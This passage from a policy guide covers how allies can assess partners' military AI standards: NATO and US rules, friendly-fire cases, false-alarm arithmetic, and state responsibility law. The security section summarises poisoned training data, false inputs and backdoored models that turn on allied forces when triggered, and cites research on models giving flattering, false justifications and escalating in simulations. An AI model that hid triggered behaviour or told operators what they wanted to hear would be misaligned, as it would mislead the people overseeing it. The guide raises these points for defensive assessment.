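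The directive easily fits all six NATO principles, as would many stricter policies and some looser ones. For example, one ally might test a detector in three climates and another only in a desert, and both could claim to have tested it within a well-defined use. NATO calls the principles a baseline but states that they do not affect or supersede existing national and international obligations, so members that already had their own rules kept them.

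The alliance set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with one nominee from each member country, to make the principles more concrete. According to the board's terms of reference, published by NATO, people in charge of AI projects inside NATO's own organisation periodically assess themselves against the principles. The board's main product was to be a certification standard, described in the terms as a "process standard". Such a standard covers how a team worked, but not how often the team's detector mistakes a farm vehicle for a launcher. National governments may use the board's tools or ignore them, and under the terms the board should avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to adoption.

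NATO began work on the standard at a meeting on 7 February 2023 and aimed to finish by the end of that year (NATO, 2023). In its revised 2024 strategy, the alliance acknowledged that it still needed a better understanding of the available testers, safety bodies and certification functions. More recently, McDermid found that NATO had no overarching standard for monitoring whether members carry out bias mitigation. C should not accept "NATO-compliant" as an answer to any question in the table.

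The principles are still useful for pressing an ally for details, because one that has promised explainability, traceability and testing has no good reason to be offended by questions about its test conditions.

Wider agreements have the same weakness, and not everyone has joined them. You can learn very little about a partner's detector from whether it has endorsed one. REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of government summits that began in The Hague in 2023. The document from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, drew on an expert commission's recommendations. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, these included human responsibility throughout a system's life and a bar on AI authorising nuclear strikes. Reuters reported from the summit that 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the document, including Britain and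 Germany, while the United States and China did not. But the United States had issued its own political declaration in 2023, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

A treaty will not settle the matter soon either. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for over a decade. According to a Washington Post report on the last day of the September 2026 session, relayed by Tan (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* for China's Xinhua agency, American and Russian diplomats had safeguards removed from the draft. These included requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably and that a human review targets identified by AI before a strike. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) agrees that the two countries weakened the text, but notes that it still affirms the need for human control and judgment. In November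 the parties agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### The American rules and the missing rewrite

The United States is the partner most allies will need to ask about, and its policy is changing. The last public version of Directive 3000.09, from January 2023, does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate" judgment over the use of force. The US government has called that word deliberately flexible and says the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon, the setting and even the function within the weapon. A person may exercise that judgment by deciding when, where and why to launch the weapon, without steering it by hand.

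The directive's procedures are more specific. Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before it reaches the forces. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for "urgent military need", but Congress must be told of waivers. If the system changes, for instance because it has learned from new data, it must be tested again.

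Two decisions in 2026 put pressure on this arrangement. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new contracting policy that requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, a demand that Anthropic later refused. The policy removes restrictions that some allies may have relied on without knowing it. It also raises the question of whose law applies, since American law may allow a use that a partner's law forbids. The Pentagon's later agreement with OpenAI refers to existing policy requirements for human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). An ally that depends on that agreement should ask whether this means the policy in force at signing or whatever replaces it.

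Then on 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. Tan reports that the government had not published a new version by late September, and there appears to have been no news of its release by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the new version without making it public. Outsiders cannot compare the new rules with their own until that is clear.

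The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, describes it as a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed it on behalf of an advocacy group for responsible AI. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to warn that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians in host countries. He asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons stationed in or passing through their territory, a question allied governments can also ask themselves.

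Allies can also ask narrower questions, such as whether the 2023 directive is still in force and, if not, whether the retesting rule has survived and who can now waive the senior review. They may also be able to learn the answers through Congress, because the law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to explain it. NSPM-11 also ordered officials to submit standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, and an ally could ask to see those.

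One clause of the memorandum is worth copying. It directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause protects the United States but not an ally that runs the same supplier's software under a different contract.

### German, British and Australian policy

Germany has set out its position mainly in coalition agreements and at the UN. The parties that formed a government in 2021 rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are wholly outside human control. In 2022 Germany joined France and several other European states in proposing two tiers of international rules. The first would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and the second would regulate other autonomous weapons.

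*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, published by Britain's Ministry of Defence in 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean a person watching in real time or limits that someone set before launch. In 2024 the ministry added an internal directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, usually known as JSP 936. It applies to military AI generally, including decision-support software that the American directive leaves out.

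Australia told the UN in 2019 that it relies on a "system of control", a series of safeguards that runs from design and legal review through testing, training and rules of engagement to the use of the weapon, rather than on any single approval. The approach is sensible, but a partner has to inspect every safeguard to know how strong the system is. In 2023 Britain and Australia joined the United States in proposing draft articles at the UN based on existing humanitarian law, which puts them closer to the United States than to Germany on whether new bans are needed.

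| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the policy is written | Directive 3000.09 (2023), with a rewrite ordered in 2026 | *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) and JSP 936 (2024) | The 2021 coalition agreement and proposals at the UN |
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | No lethal weapon wholly outside human control |
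| Legal review of new weapons | Its own policy requires one; it has not ratified the treaty that does | Required by treaty, under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions | Required by the same treaty |
| Does the rule on the human role cover targeting software that is not part of a weapon? | No | Not directly, though JSP 936 covers such software as AI | Not directly |
| What a partner still has to ask | What counts as appropriate for this system? | Would limits set before launch be enough here? | How little human involvement would still count as control? |

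A single weapon could satisfy all three policies in the second row, even though their wording seems to run from loose to strict. For example, a drone might circle a fixed area for 30 minutes and attack any radar of a type that an officer chose before launch. An American official could call that judgment appropriate, a British official could point to the limits on time and place, and a German official could say that an officer in a chain of command chose the target type and the area. All three might also reject the same drone over a city. Any difference between these countries will show up in the rules for a particular system. Policies also change, so anyone using the table should first confirm that each document is still in force.

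### Are the American rules too loose?

Defenders of the American approach argue that a fixed standard would be wrong in too many situations. The Lieber Institute essay, by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, sets out the arguments that American diplomats repeat in Geneva. The diplomats say that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, in telling civilians from combatants, weighing civilian harm against military gain, and taking precautions. They also say that commanders remain accountable, and that a rigid rule would hold back forces whose enemies have none. Mako and Al-Thani argue that a system that shoots down drones in a high-threat area may need less human input at the moment of firing than a loitering munition over a crowded city, and it is hard to disagree. CSIS adds that caution carries its own risks, because Russia is already using fully autonomous systems in Ukraine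 and learning from every engagement.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets more requirements than NATO's AI principles do, and states them more plainly. A small ally with a strict ban on "killer robots" may have no rules comparable to the directive's on senior approval or retesting.

Critics reply that an undefined standard cannot stop anyone. Mako and Al-Thani themselves doubt that it would hold in a long war. They cite Israel's Lavender system, which generated tens of thousands of human targets in Gaza. Operators reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each, and the error rate was around 10%, which would mean thousands of people were wrongly identified. Because Israel's systems and rules differ from American ones, the case is evidence of how volume affects human review, not of American conduct. It suggests that an ally should ask how many targets an officer approves in an hour.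 Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) goes further and treats the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

That goes beyond the evidence, because a customer can refuse a supplier's veto and still keep strict rules of its own. The 2023 directive looks adequate for the weapons it covers, provided that the Pentagon carries out the tests. It may not, since its own budget request would cut the funding of its operational test office by two-thirds, according to Liang. The larger gap for an ally is the software outside the directive, which now does much of the target-finding. Even if allies judge the 2023 text favourably, they cannot extend that judgment to a successor they have not read.

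### When practice differs from the written rule

Forces sometimes use their systems more cautiously than either the technology or the policy would allow. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can find and track targets and carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril markets it as supervised by an operator who can step in. In a 2023 interview, though, the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on each attack. This is the manufacturer's own account, so a partner would want to confirm it with the crews.

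A partner's practice can also be looser than its stated policy. The Turkish firm STM says a human operator is meant to carry out precision strikes with its Kargu-2 drone. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the drone's use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had chosen its own targets, which STM disputes. Better records might have settled the disagreement, which remains unresolved.

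As with undeclared caveats, C needs to check the ministry's answers with the people who use the system before testing it. C can ask operators when they last rejected a recommendation and what happened next. It can sit in on an exercise and measure the time between a detection and its approval. It can also ask for the number of waivers in the past year, which is often easier to release than the reasons for them.

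When a partner's practice is stricter than its policy, C should still write down what the policy permits and ask what keeps the practice strict. According to Just Security, the approval step on the Altius comes from both the system's design and standard operating procedure. Removing a restraint built into the design would probably take an engineer. If the restraint is only a procedure, a commander under pressure could relax it without any new software, and C might never hear of the change if it is relying on last year's conversation with the crews.

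## Tracing how a partner's error could reach you

A gap between two partners' standards matters only if an error can travel across it. If A uses a badly tested detector only to guard its own depots, C can leave it alone. For every other system on its list, C should trace how a mistake could reach its own people, decisions or networks. There are four routes to follow:

- A partner's system fires on C's forces.
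- A partner's output enters C's decisions, and C attacks the wrong target.
- A partner's action provokes an enemy, who hits back at C.
- An attacker uses a partner's weak security to get into C's network, or to corrupt data that C relies on.

Errors in recent coalitions have killed people through the first two routes, and official investigators have determined how. There is less evidence for the other two routes, at least where AI is involved.

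### The partner's system fires on your forces

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two British Tornado aircraft were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A US Army Patriot battery, a unit that fires guided missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft, was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its software classified the second Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew fired, and both men in the Tornado died instantly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, which traced the error through several steps:

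1. The Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado's descent towards the base fitted them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected what Iraq was known to have.
2. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic query. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is equipment that answers such queries with a code. The Tornado gave no answer because its IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, and nothing in the cockpit warned the crew.
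3. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have those codes loaded.
4. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they could not see the wider air picture.
5. They had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

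The board listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The crew still made the decision to fire, and they followed their rules of engagement. The Patriot of 2003 applied criteria that engineers had programmed, whereas a modern detector learns from data. The case still matters for AI because the crew accepted a machine's label that they had almost no means of checking.

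The case also shows the danger of looking only at the partner. The faulty IFF was British, and the coalition's air planners had written the return procedures without taking account of where the Patriot batteries were. Even a perfect description of the American software would not have revealed either problem to an official in London.

Ten days later, on 2 April, two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy as he flew his F/A-18C back to the carrier Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). This time the Patriot system had misidentified a friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile. Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026), a post on a Norwegian air defence blog, adds that two batteries made the same mistake separately, and that the command centre grew more confident because they agreed. If that account is right, their agreement was weak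 evidence, because two copies of the same software will often be wrong about the same aircraft.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined both losses. Its task force found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The main air defence systems also shared far less information than people assumed. The Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack but not the Iraq war, where there were nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

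It also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. A rule that made crews wait longer would have protected the Tornado, but the same delay against a real missile could have led to the deaths of the people underneath. The right delay depends on how many missiles and how many friendly aircraft are likely to be in the sky, and a partner may have set its procedure for a war with different numbers of each.

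The most recent coalition case probably involved no faulty software. On 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. In its first statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), US Central Command (CENTCOM) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said the cause was under investigation. Many people took this to mean a ground battery. Two days later the Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets, firing three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace. Officials had not confirmed this when Ryan summarised the reports for the aviation site AVweb in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*.

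The American crews may have had no warning. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) points out that the F-15E's crew cannot detect a heat-seeking missile in flight. Even if the Kuwaiti jet had used its radar, the Americans might not have worried, because friendly Kuwaiti fighters were in the area hunting drones.

If the reports are correct, a human pilot made the mistake, and two allied air forces had failed to make sure each knew where the other was. Even a full test report on every computer in the Kuwaiti air force might not have prevented the loss of the three American aircraft.

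Friendly fire also happens within one country's forces. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz, and CENTCOM's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Forces that share every rule and supplier still shoot at each other, so C should blame its partner's standards only for the danger they add.

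C can trace this route by marking on a map every place where its forces will come within reach of a partner's weapons. For each weapon, it should ask how the operators would recognise C's forces if the first means of identification failed. In 2003 the second means was the unencrypted code, and a phone call to the battery might have revealed that the code was missing.

### The partner's output enters your decisions

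On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a site in Hawija, Iraq, where the Islamic State group (ISIS) was building car bombs. The coalition had calculated that the strike would kill no civilians. But the buildings held a large store of explosives that the intelligence services had missed, and when it blew up it killed at least 70 civilians, or at least 85 by the count of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation. The public did not learn until 2019 that the aircraft had been Dutch.

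A Dutch commission of inquiry led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former minister, published its report in January 2025, and an addendum a year later summarised and extended its findings (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2026). The United States and its closest intelligence partners selected the targets and shared the underlying intelligence only among themselves. The Netherlands was outside this group, so it took the intelligence on trust when judging whether a strike was lawful.

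The Dutch did have a check, a red-card holder in the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar. But this officer had no Dutch intelligence analyst and no military lawyer to consult, although the Americans had told the Netherlands what staff it should bring. In October 2014 a Dutch serviceman in Qatar had written that he was not allowed to see the calculation of expected damage to civilians and had to trust that it was correct.

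The pilot was supposed to be a second safeguard but had no say in whether to break off the attack, the commission found, according to DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025). The defence minister at the time had told parliament that the pilot could have done so if worried about the risks.

Better staffing might not have prevented the deaths, because the available intelligence did not mention the explosives. But the Dutch had reason for doubt even without knowing about them. The commission concluded that both the Dutch and the American military should have known that people lived in the industrial area around the target. It credited the Dutch with acting carefully when they moved the attack from nine in the evening to midnight, but a later hour protects only workers who go home and does nothing for families who sleep there. Documents obtained by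 Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, show that the red-card holder knew the damage could exceed the official estimate. Airwars also learned that at least one other ally had refused the strike based on the available intelligence, so an ally with the same limited access could say no.

In October 2014, the Dutch military intelligence service warned the head of the armed forces that Dutch staff at the coalition's headquarters could not see the underlying data. Getting into a better position to check it would have taken dozens of full-time staff, several million euros and up to a year, but the government had already told parliament how many people it would send. The service did not join the work on targets at the air operations centre until mid-2016.

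A partner can also cause an error by passing on old information. In March 2016 a Dutch aircraft bombed a building at the University of Mosul on American intelligence that was seven weeks old. The ISIS members had apparently left, and the strike killed seven civilians from families who were moving out. According to Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm*, seven weeks was within the coalition's limit, so both partners could have followed every rule and still hit the wrong people. C should therefore ask for the date of a partner's information.

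None of these errors required AI, but a partner's software could repeat them much faster. Dutch F-16s used weapons just over 2,100 times in their two deployments against ISIS, according to the Dutch government. American forces using Maven struck about half that many targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. At that pace, a partner's error rate in nominating targets matters more than any single mistake.

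### How a good detector produces mostly wrong targets

Suppose A's detector examines 10,000 vehicles and buildings, of which 100 are real targets. It finds 95 of the targets, but its false-alarm rate is 2%, so it also wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless objects. A therefore sends its partners 293 nominations, of which only 95, about 32%, are correct. These numbers are illustrative.

The result surprises most people because 2% sounds small. But it is 2% of a very large number of harmless objects, while the 95% applies to only a few real targets. In general, let *p* be the proportion of objects that are real targets, *d* the share of real targets that the system detects, and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of nominations that are right is then

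*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If reviewers catch a share *r* of the false alarms, *f* becomes *f*(1 − *r*). The table shows the effect on A's detector, assuming for now that the reviewers never throw out a real target.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms that reviewers catch | False alarms that remain | Share of remaining nominations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 198 | 32% |
| 2% | 30% | About 139 | 41% |
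| 2% | 80% | About 40 | 71% |
| 0.5% | None | About 50 | 66% |
| 0.5% | 30% | About 35 | 73% |

Careful reviewers and a better detector both make a large difference. Reviewers who miss most of the errors do slightly better with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% than excellent reviewers do with a rate of 2%. A partner that answers every question about its detector with "a human checks everything" is relying on the reviewers to make up for the detector's errors.

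The formula also shows how a partner can honestly report a figure that misleads C. If A tested the detector on equal numbers of launchers and farm vehicles, about 98% of its nominations would have been right. That share drops to 32% when only one object in a hundred is a launcher. If the coalition then destroys launchers until only 10 of the 10,000 objects are launchers, fewer than one nomination in twenty is right, although nobody has changed the software.

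The Patriot cases show the same effect. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a very low rate, about one in 20,000. But there were so few enemy missiles that friendly aircraft made up two of the eleven objects the Defense Science Board's summary describes Patriots engaging.

C also needs to know how A counts its false alarms. If A relies on aerial video after each strike, it will miss many of them. Just Security cites an internal American review of 21 cases in which ground investigations found civilian casualties. Aerial video had missed the casualties in 19 of those cases. Because someone had a reason to investigate these cases, they don't give a miss rate for all strikes, but they suggest that a low official figure may partly reflect the limits of aerial video.

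### Why reviewers miss the errors

Whether a reviewer catches 80% of false alarms or 30% can depend on how much time they have. One officer who spends ten minutes on each of the 293 nominations needs about 49 hours. At twenty seconds each, the reported pace of Israel's Lavender reviews, the same officer finishes in under two hours. A commander who wants the list by tonight is therefore choosing the faster review. Extra time also lets new evidence arrive, as it would have when the Tornado changed course.

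Adding reviewers helps only if they can see the evidence. If C receives a label and coordinates without the video, its officer can check whether the coordinates fall on a hospital but not whether the object is a launcher. IAPS notes that people check less when software has combined several analytical steps into a single recommendation. They are also more likely to accept an output that matches what they expected. An officer who has been told that launchers are moving along a road will probably not look hard for signs that the truck is something else.

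Confirmation from a second system may be worth less than it seems. In the strike on the truck, B's language model summarises earlier reports about the launcher. If those reports came from A's detector on previous days, C's officer appears to have two sources that agree but has only one. C can check for this by asking where each report in the summary originally came from.

Language models can also generate false justifications for a wrong answer and make users more willing to accept it, according to CSET. So an officer who asks the software to explain its answer, as they should, may become more confident in a mistake. IAPS adds that a model may give operators answers they want to hear, for example by understating the expected harm to civilians when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. Researchers have observed these faults in experiments with advanced models, but IAPS treats their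 effect on military operations as plausible rather than demonstrated.

People also defer to whoever has the better equipment. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Norsk Luftvern recounts that a nearby American frigate, the Sides, had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Its captain assumed that the Vincennes, with its more advanced Aegis combat system, had information he lacked, and kept his assessment to himself. A small ally's officers could easily make the same assumption about the United States.

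In a more recent American case, in December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two of its own side's fighters over the Red Sea and hit one. According to Norsk Luftvern's account of the Navy's investigation, the ship's IFF had malfunctioned repeatedly in the days around the incident, but the people on duty trusted it because they didn't know it wasn't working. They were also under time pressure because an attack had begun earlier than they expected.

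Telling reviewers to be more suspicious is not enough, because they may also reject real targets. If the reviewers who catch 80% of the false alarms also reject 20% of the genuine launchers, 24 of the original 100 launchers can still fire, including the five that the detector missed. The share of correct nominations also falls, from 71% to about 66%. A government has to decide which mistake it fears more in a given operation, and its partner may have decided differently.

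The combined evidence is strong that hurried people who trust a system check it badly. But C cannot infer from it what share of errors its own officers would catch using A's detector on C's screens at the pace of the planned operation. C would have to measure that by slipping known errors into an exercise.

### The partner's action draws you into an escalation

C can suffer from a partner's decision that it had no part in. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran retaliated against military bases in Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Norsk Luftvern. American forces operate from three main air bases in Kuwait (Jennings, 2026, *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti 'friendly fire', crews eject*). One of the Iranian drones that entered Kuwait hit a base and killed six Americans. In the same attack, if the reports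 are right, a Kuwaiti pilot defending his country's airspace shot down three American jets in friendly fire.

Governments took those decisions deliberately. A software error could start a similar sequence:

1. A's detector labels a truck just across a border as a rocket launcher. The truck belongs to the army of a country that is not in the war.
2. A's own aircraft destroys it. Nobody asks C, because C has no part in the strike.
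3. The neighbouring country blames the whole coalition and fires at its nearest base, which is in C.
4. C's government learns about the truck after the missiles land. It has to decide whether to shoot back before it knows that the first strike was a mistake.

AI could make the third and fourth steps harder to stop. Erik Lin-Greenberg argued in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* that faster combat would leave leaders less time for the debate and compromise that alliances depend on. He also expected rivals to use AI to spread false information that would make allies doubt one another's commitments. If C's government cannot tell whether A's apology is sincere, or whether A sent it at all, a mistake becomes much harder to contain.

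The software may also favour escalation. IAPS cites research in which advanced language models tended strongly to escalate in simulated nuclear crises when time was short. This finding is more relevant to software that gives a commander a ranked list of responses to an attack than to a platform that matches aircraft to trucks, where it does not directly apply. It is especially relevant if A's commander sees the list and C's does not.

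A shared map can also prevent an error. If B's platform had shown the border and the neighbouring army's positions correctly, someone might have stopped A's strike. Keeping A out of the platform would not make C any safer from retaliation as long as A's aircraft fly from C's bases. The useful questions for C are what a partner could do from its territory or with its data, whom an enemy would blame, and how soon C would hear about it.

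### The partner's weak security opens your network

An attacker who wants to reach a well-defended country may find it easier to start with its partner. In the strike on the truck, C sends B the position and fuel state of its aircraft so that B's platform can choose one. If B protects that platform badly, an enemy who breaks in can see where C's aircraft are and how long they can stay in the air, without breaking into any of C's computers. Depending on how the two networks connect, the attacker may then be able to enter C's own systems.

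Besides theft, there is a danger that an attacker could change what C sees. IAPS describes three ways of doing so. The first is to corrupt a model's training data so that the model learns small errors that are hard to detect afterwards. The second is to feed a sound model false inputs during an operation, such as fake sensor readings. The third is to tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until a particular condition appears, then acts against its operators, for instance by targeting allied forces.

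The false-alarm calculation doesn't account for these attacks. The 198 mistakes in the example occur wherever the detector is weak, but an attacker can choose where mistakes occur. A few false detections beside a school could do the coalition more harm than 200 scattered across empty fields. An attacker could also make the detector miss real launchers, and reviewers wouldn't catch those errors because they examine only the objects the system flags.

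False data can also look more trustworthy as it moves between partners. Suppose an enemy breaks into A's drone feed and inserts a fake launcher. B's platform combines the feed with other data and passes the result to C, whose officer sees a symbol on a map from B, a partner with excellent security. A check on B alone would miss the break-in at A, so C should trace each piece of data to its source and ask who protects it there. A hidden fault in a supplier's model could spread even more widely, since it would reach every country that runs the same version.

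Researchers have demonstrated the tampered models and other attacks in experiments, while the coalition cases in Iraq and Kuwait came from ordinary faults and mistakes. An error in an ally's detector is therefore not enough reason for C to suspect sabotage. But a good test record is weaker evidence against sabotage than against accidental error. IAPS points to research suggesting that hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including tests in which specialists try to provoke it. C could test A's detector on thousands of images in every kind of weather and still not include the image that triggers the hidden behaviour.

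## Working out what you would answer for in law

Suppose the truck that A's detector labelled as a rocket launcher was carrying a family to market, and C's bomb killed them. Any of the three governments could be asked whether it broke international law, and C's lawyers should work out their answer before the aircraft takes off. They first ask whose act the strike would be. If it would be a partner's, they ask whether C's help would make C responsible too. C also has its own duties, such as reviewing new weapons and investigating deaths.

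The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out most of the rules on responsibility in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

### Whose act was it?

A state answers for what its armed forces do. C's officer approved the strike and C's aircraft dropped the bomb, so the strike is C's act even though A's software mislabelled the truck. This is usually true even when C's forces serve under a NATO commander, because C's government keeps full command of them.

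A strike can also be the act of two states at once. In the Kunduz airstrike of September 2009, American F-15s bombed two fuel tankers that had become stuck in a riverbed after insurgents stole them. A German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered the strike after an informant insisted that everyone around the tankers was an insurgent. If the strike was unlawful, Germany could be responsible through the colonel who ordered it and the United States through the pilots who carried it out. Under the Articles, each state responsible for the same unlawful act can be held to account for it. A government therefore takes on much more legal risk by ordering a strike than by supplying a photograph.

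Software makes it harder to say which human act counts. Boutin points out in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that state responsibility depends on something people did or failed to do. If an officer can see the target and has real control, the relevant act is the officer's decision. If an air defence system fires in automatic mode, the relevant act is the decision to switch it on and set its limits. Decision-support software falls between these cases. An officer with twenty seconds to decide and no video may have so little influence that the relevant act is the earlier decision to rely on the software.

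Boutin concludes that there is no "responsibility gap" for states, because someone in the government or armed forces always made a choice. Other scholars reach the same conclusion more directly, by pointing out that a state already answers for everything its forces do in their official capacity. This simpler argument is enough for most cases, but Boutin's is a useful warning to ministries. The official who connects C's headquarters to A's detector without checking the detector's reliability may be making the decision that a court later examines.

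C cannot pass its responsibility to a supplier either. It might recover money from the supplier under the contract, but the strike remains C's act. Boutin argues that a state buying military AI must actively seek information from the seller, and that neither secrecy nor technical complexity excuses it.

### When a partner strikes with your help

Now suppose that A carries out the strike itself and C only sends drone video. C may be responsible under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility for aid or assistance, meaning help given to another state's wrongful act, if four elements are present.

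There must be a wrongful act, which means A has to break international law. Breaking C's policy is not enough. If C requires a ten-minute review of each target and A allows one minute, that difference alone does not make A's strike unlawful. A civilian death does not by itself prove a violation either. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and an attack that goes wrong after proper checks is generally not a breach.

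C must also have contributed to the act. *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law* (Milanovic, 2021) says the help need not have been essential. The test in the Commission's commentary is whether it "contributed significantly", which excludes trivial help. In the Commission's view, merely failing to act does not count either. Video in which A's detector found the truck would easily qualify, but a weather forecast sent to the whole coalition probably would not.

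C must have known of the circumstances that made the act wrongful. Lawyers disagree about how much C must have known, and whether C must also have intended to help.

Finally, both states must share the obligation, so that the act would have been unlawful if C had done it. The obligation must have the same content for both states, but it can come from different treaties. If C has joined a treaty that bans a weapon and A has not, A's use of the weapon may be lawful, in which case C has not helped with a wrongful act. Some treaties, such as the cluster munitions treaty, deal with this situation directly.

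A state that meets all four conditions is responsible for its own help but not for the strike itself, so it may owe less compensation. It must also stop helping.

### What a helper has to know

Article 16 applies only if the assisting state acts "with knowledge of the circumstances of the internationally wrongful act". The Commission's commentary adds that the state must have helped "with a view to facilitating" that act, which sounds like a requirement of intent. A government that sells weapons to a partner it knows will commit war crimes meets the knowledge requirement, but it might not meet the intent requirement if it only wants the money.

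Supporters of the knowledge test think it absurd for that government to escape responsibility. An official who knowingly helps with an international crime can be criminally responsible, and they see no reason to treat the official's state more leniently. Supporters of the intent test reply that states have never accepted such a broad rule. They argue that governments regularly help partners with poor records, for instance against terrorism, and that a knowledge test might stop useful cooperation. Most governments have said nothing about this.

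The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, avoided choosing in the 2007 *Bosnian Genocide* case. Yugoslavia had supported the Bosnian Serb forces that carried out the Srebrenica genocide. The court did not find Yugoslavia complicit, because there was no evidence that its authorities were "clearly aware" that genocide was under way or about to begin. But it held Yugoslavia responsible for breaching a separate duty to prevent genocide, which arises once a state knows, or should know, of a serious risk.

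Milanovic argues that Article 16 covers a government that helps with a wrongful act in any of three states of mind: it wants the act to happen, it doesn't want the act but knows its help will facilitate it, or it would have known but avoided finding out. This reading makes good sense because it holds the arms seller responsible without doing the same to everyone whose partner has an imperfect record. But it is a scholar's interpretation, and a government that prefers the intent test can cite the commentary.

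A state's knowledge is the knowledge of the people who act for it, however junior they are. That creates a problem when agencies don't share information. C's testers may know that A's detector mistakes farm vehicles for launchers in snow, while the officer who sends A the video has never heard of the fault. Milanovic identifies this as a major difficulty in intelligence sharing, where no one may ever combine what different people know.

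### Rules that require less knowledge

The four Geneva Conventions begin with a promise to "respect and to ensure respect for" them in all circumstances. The International Committee of the Red Cross reads this as covering a state's partners as well as its own forces. On that reading, C must not assist A's violations and must also use its influence to prevent them. The duty can arise from what C should have known, so ignorance is a weaker defence than under Article 16. The United States rejects this wider reading of the law, though the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, said in 2016 that it promotes compliance by its partners as a matter of policy.

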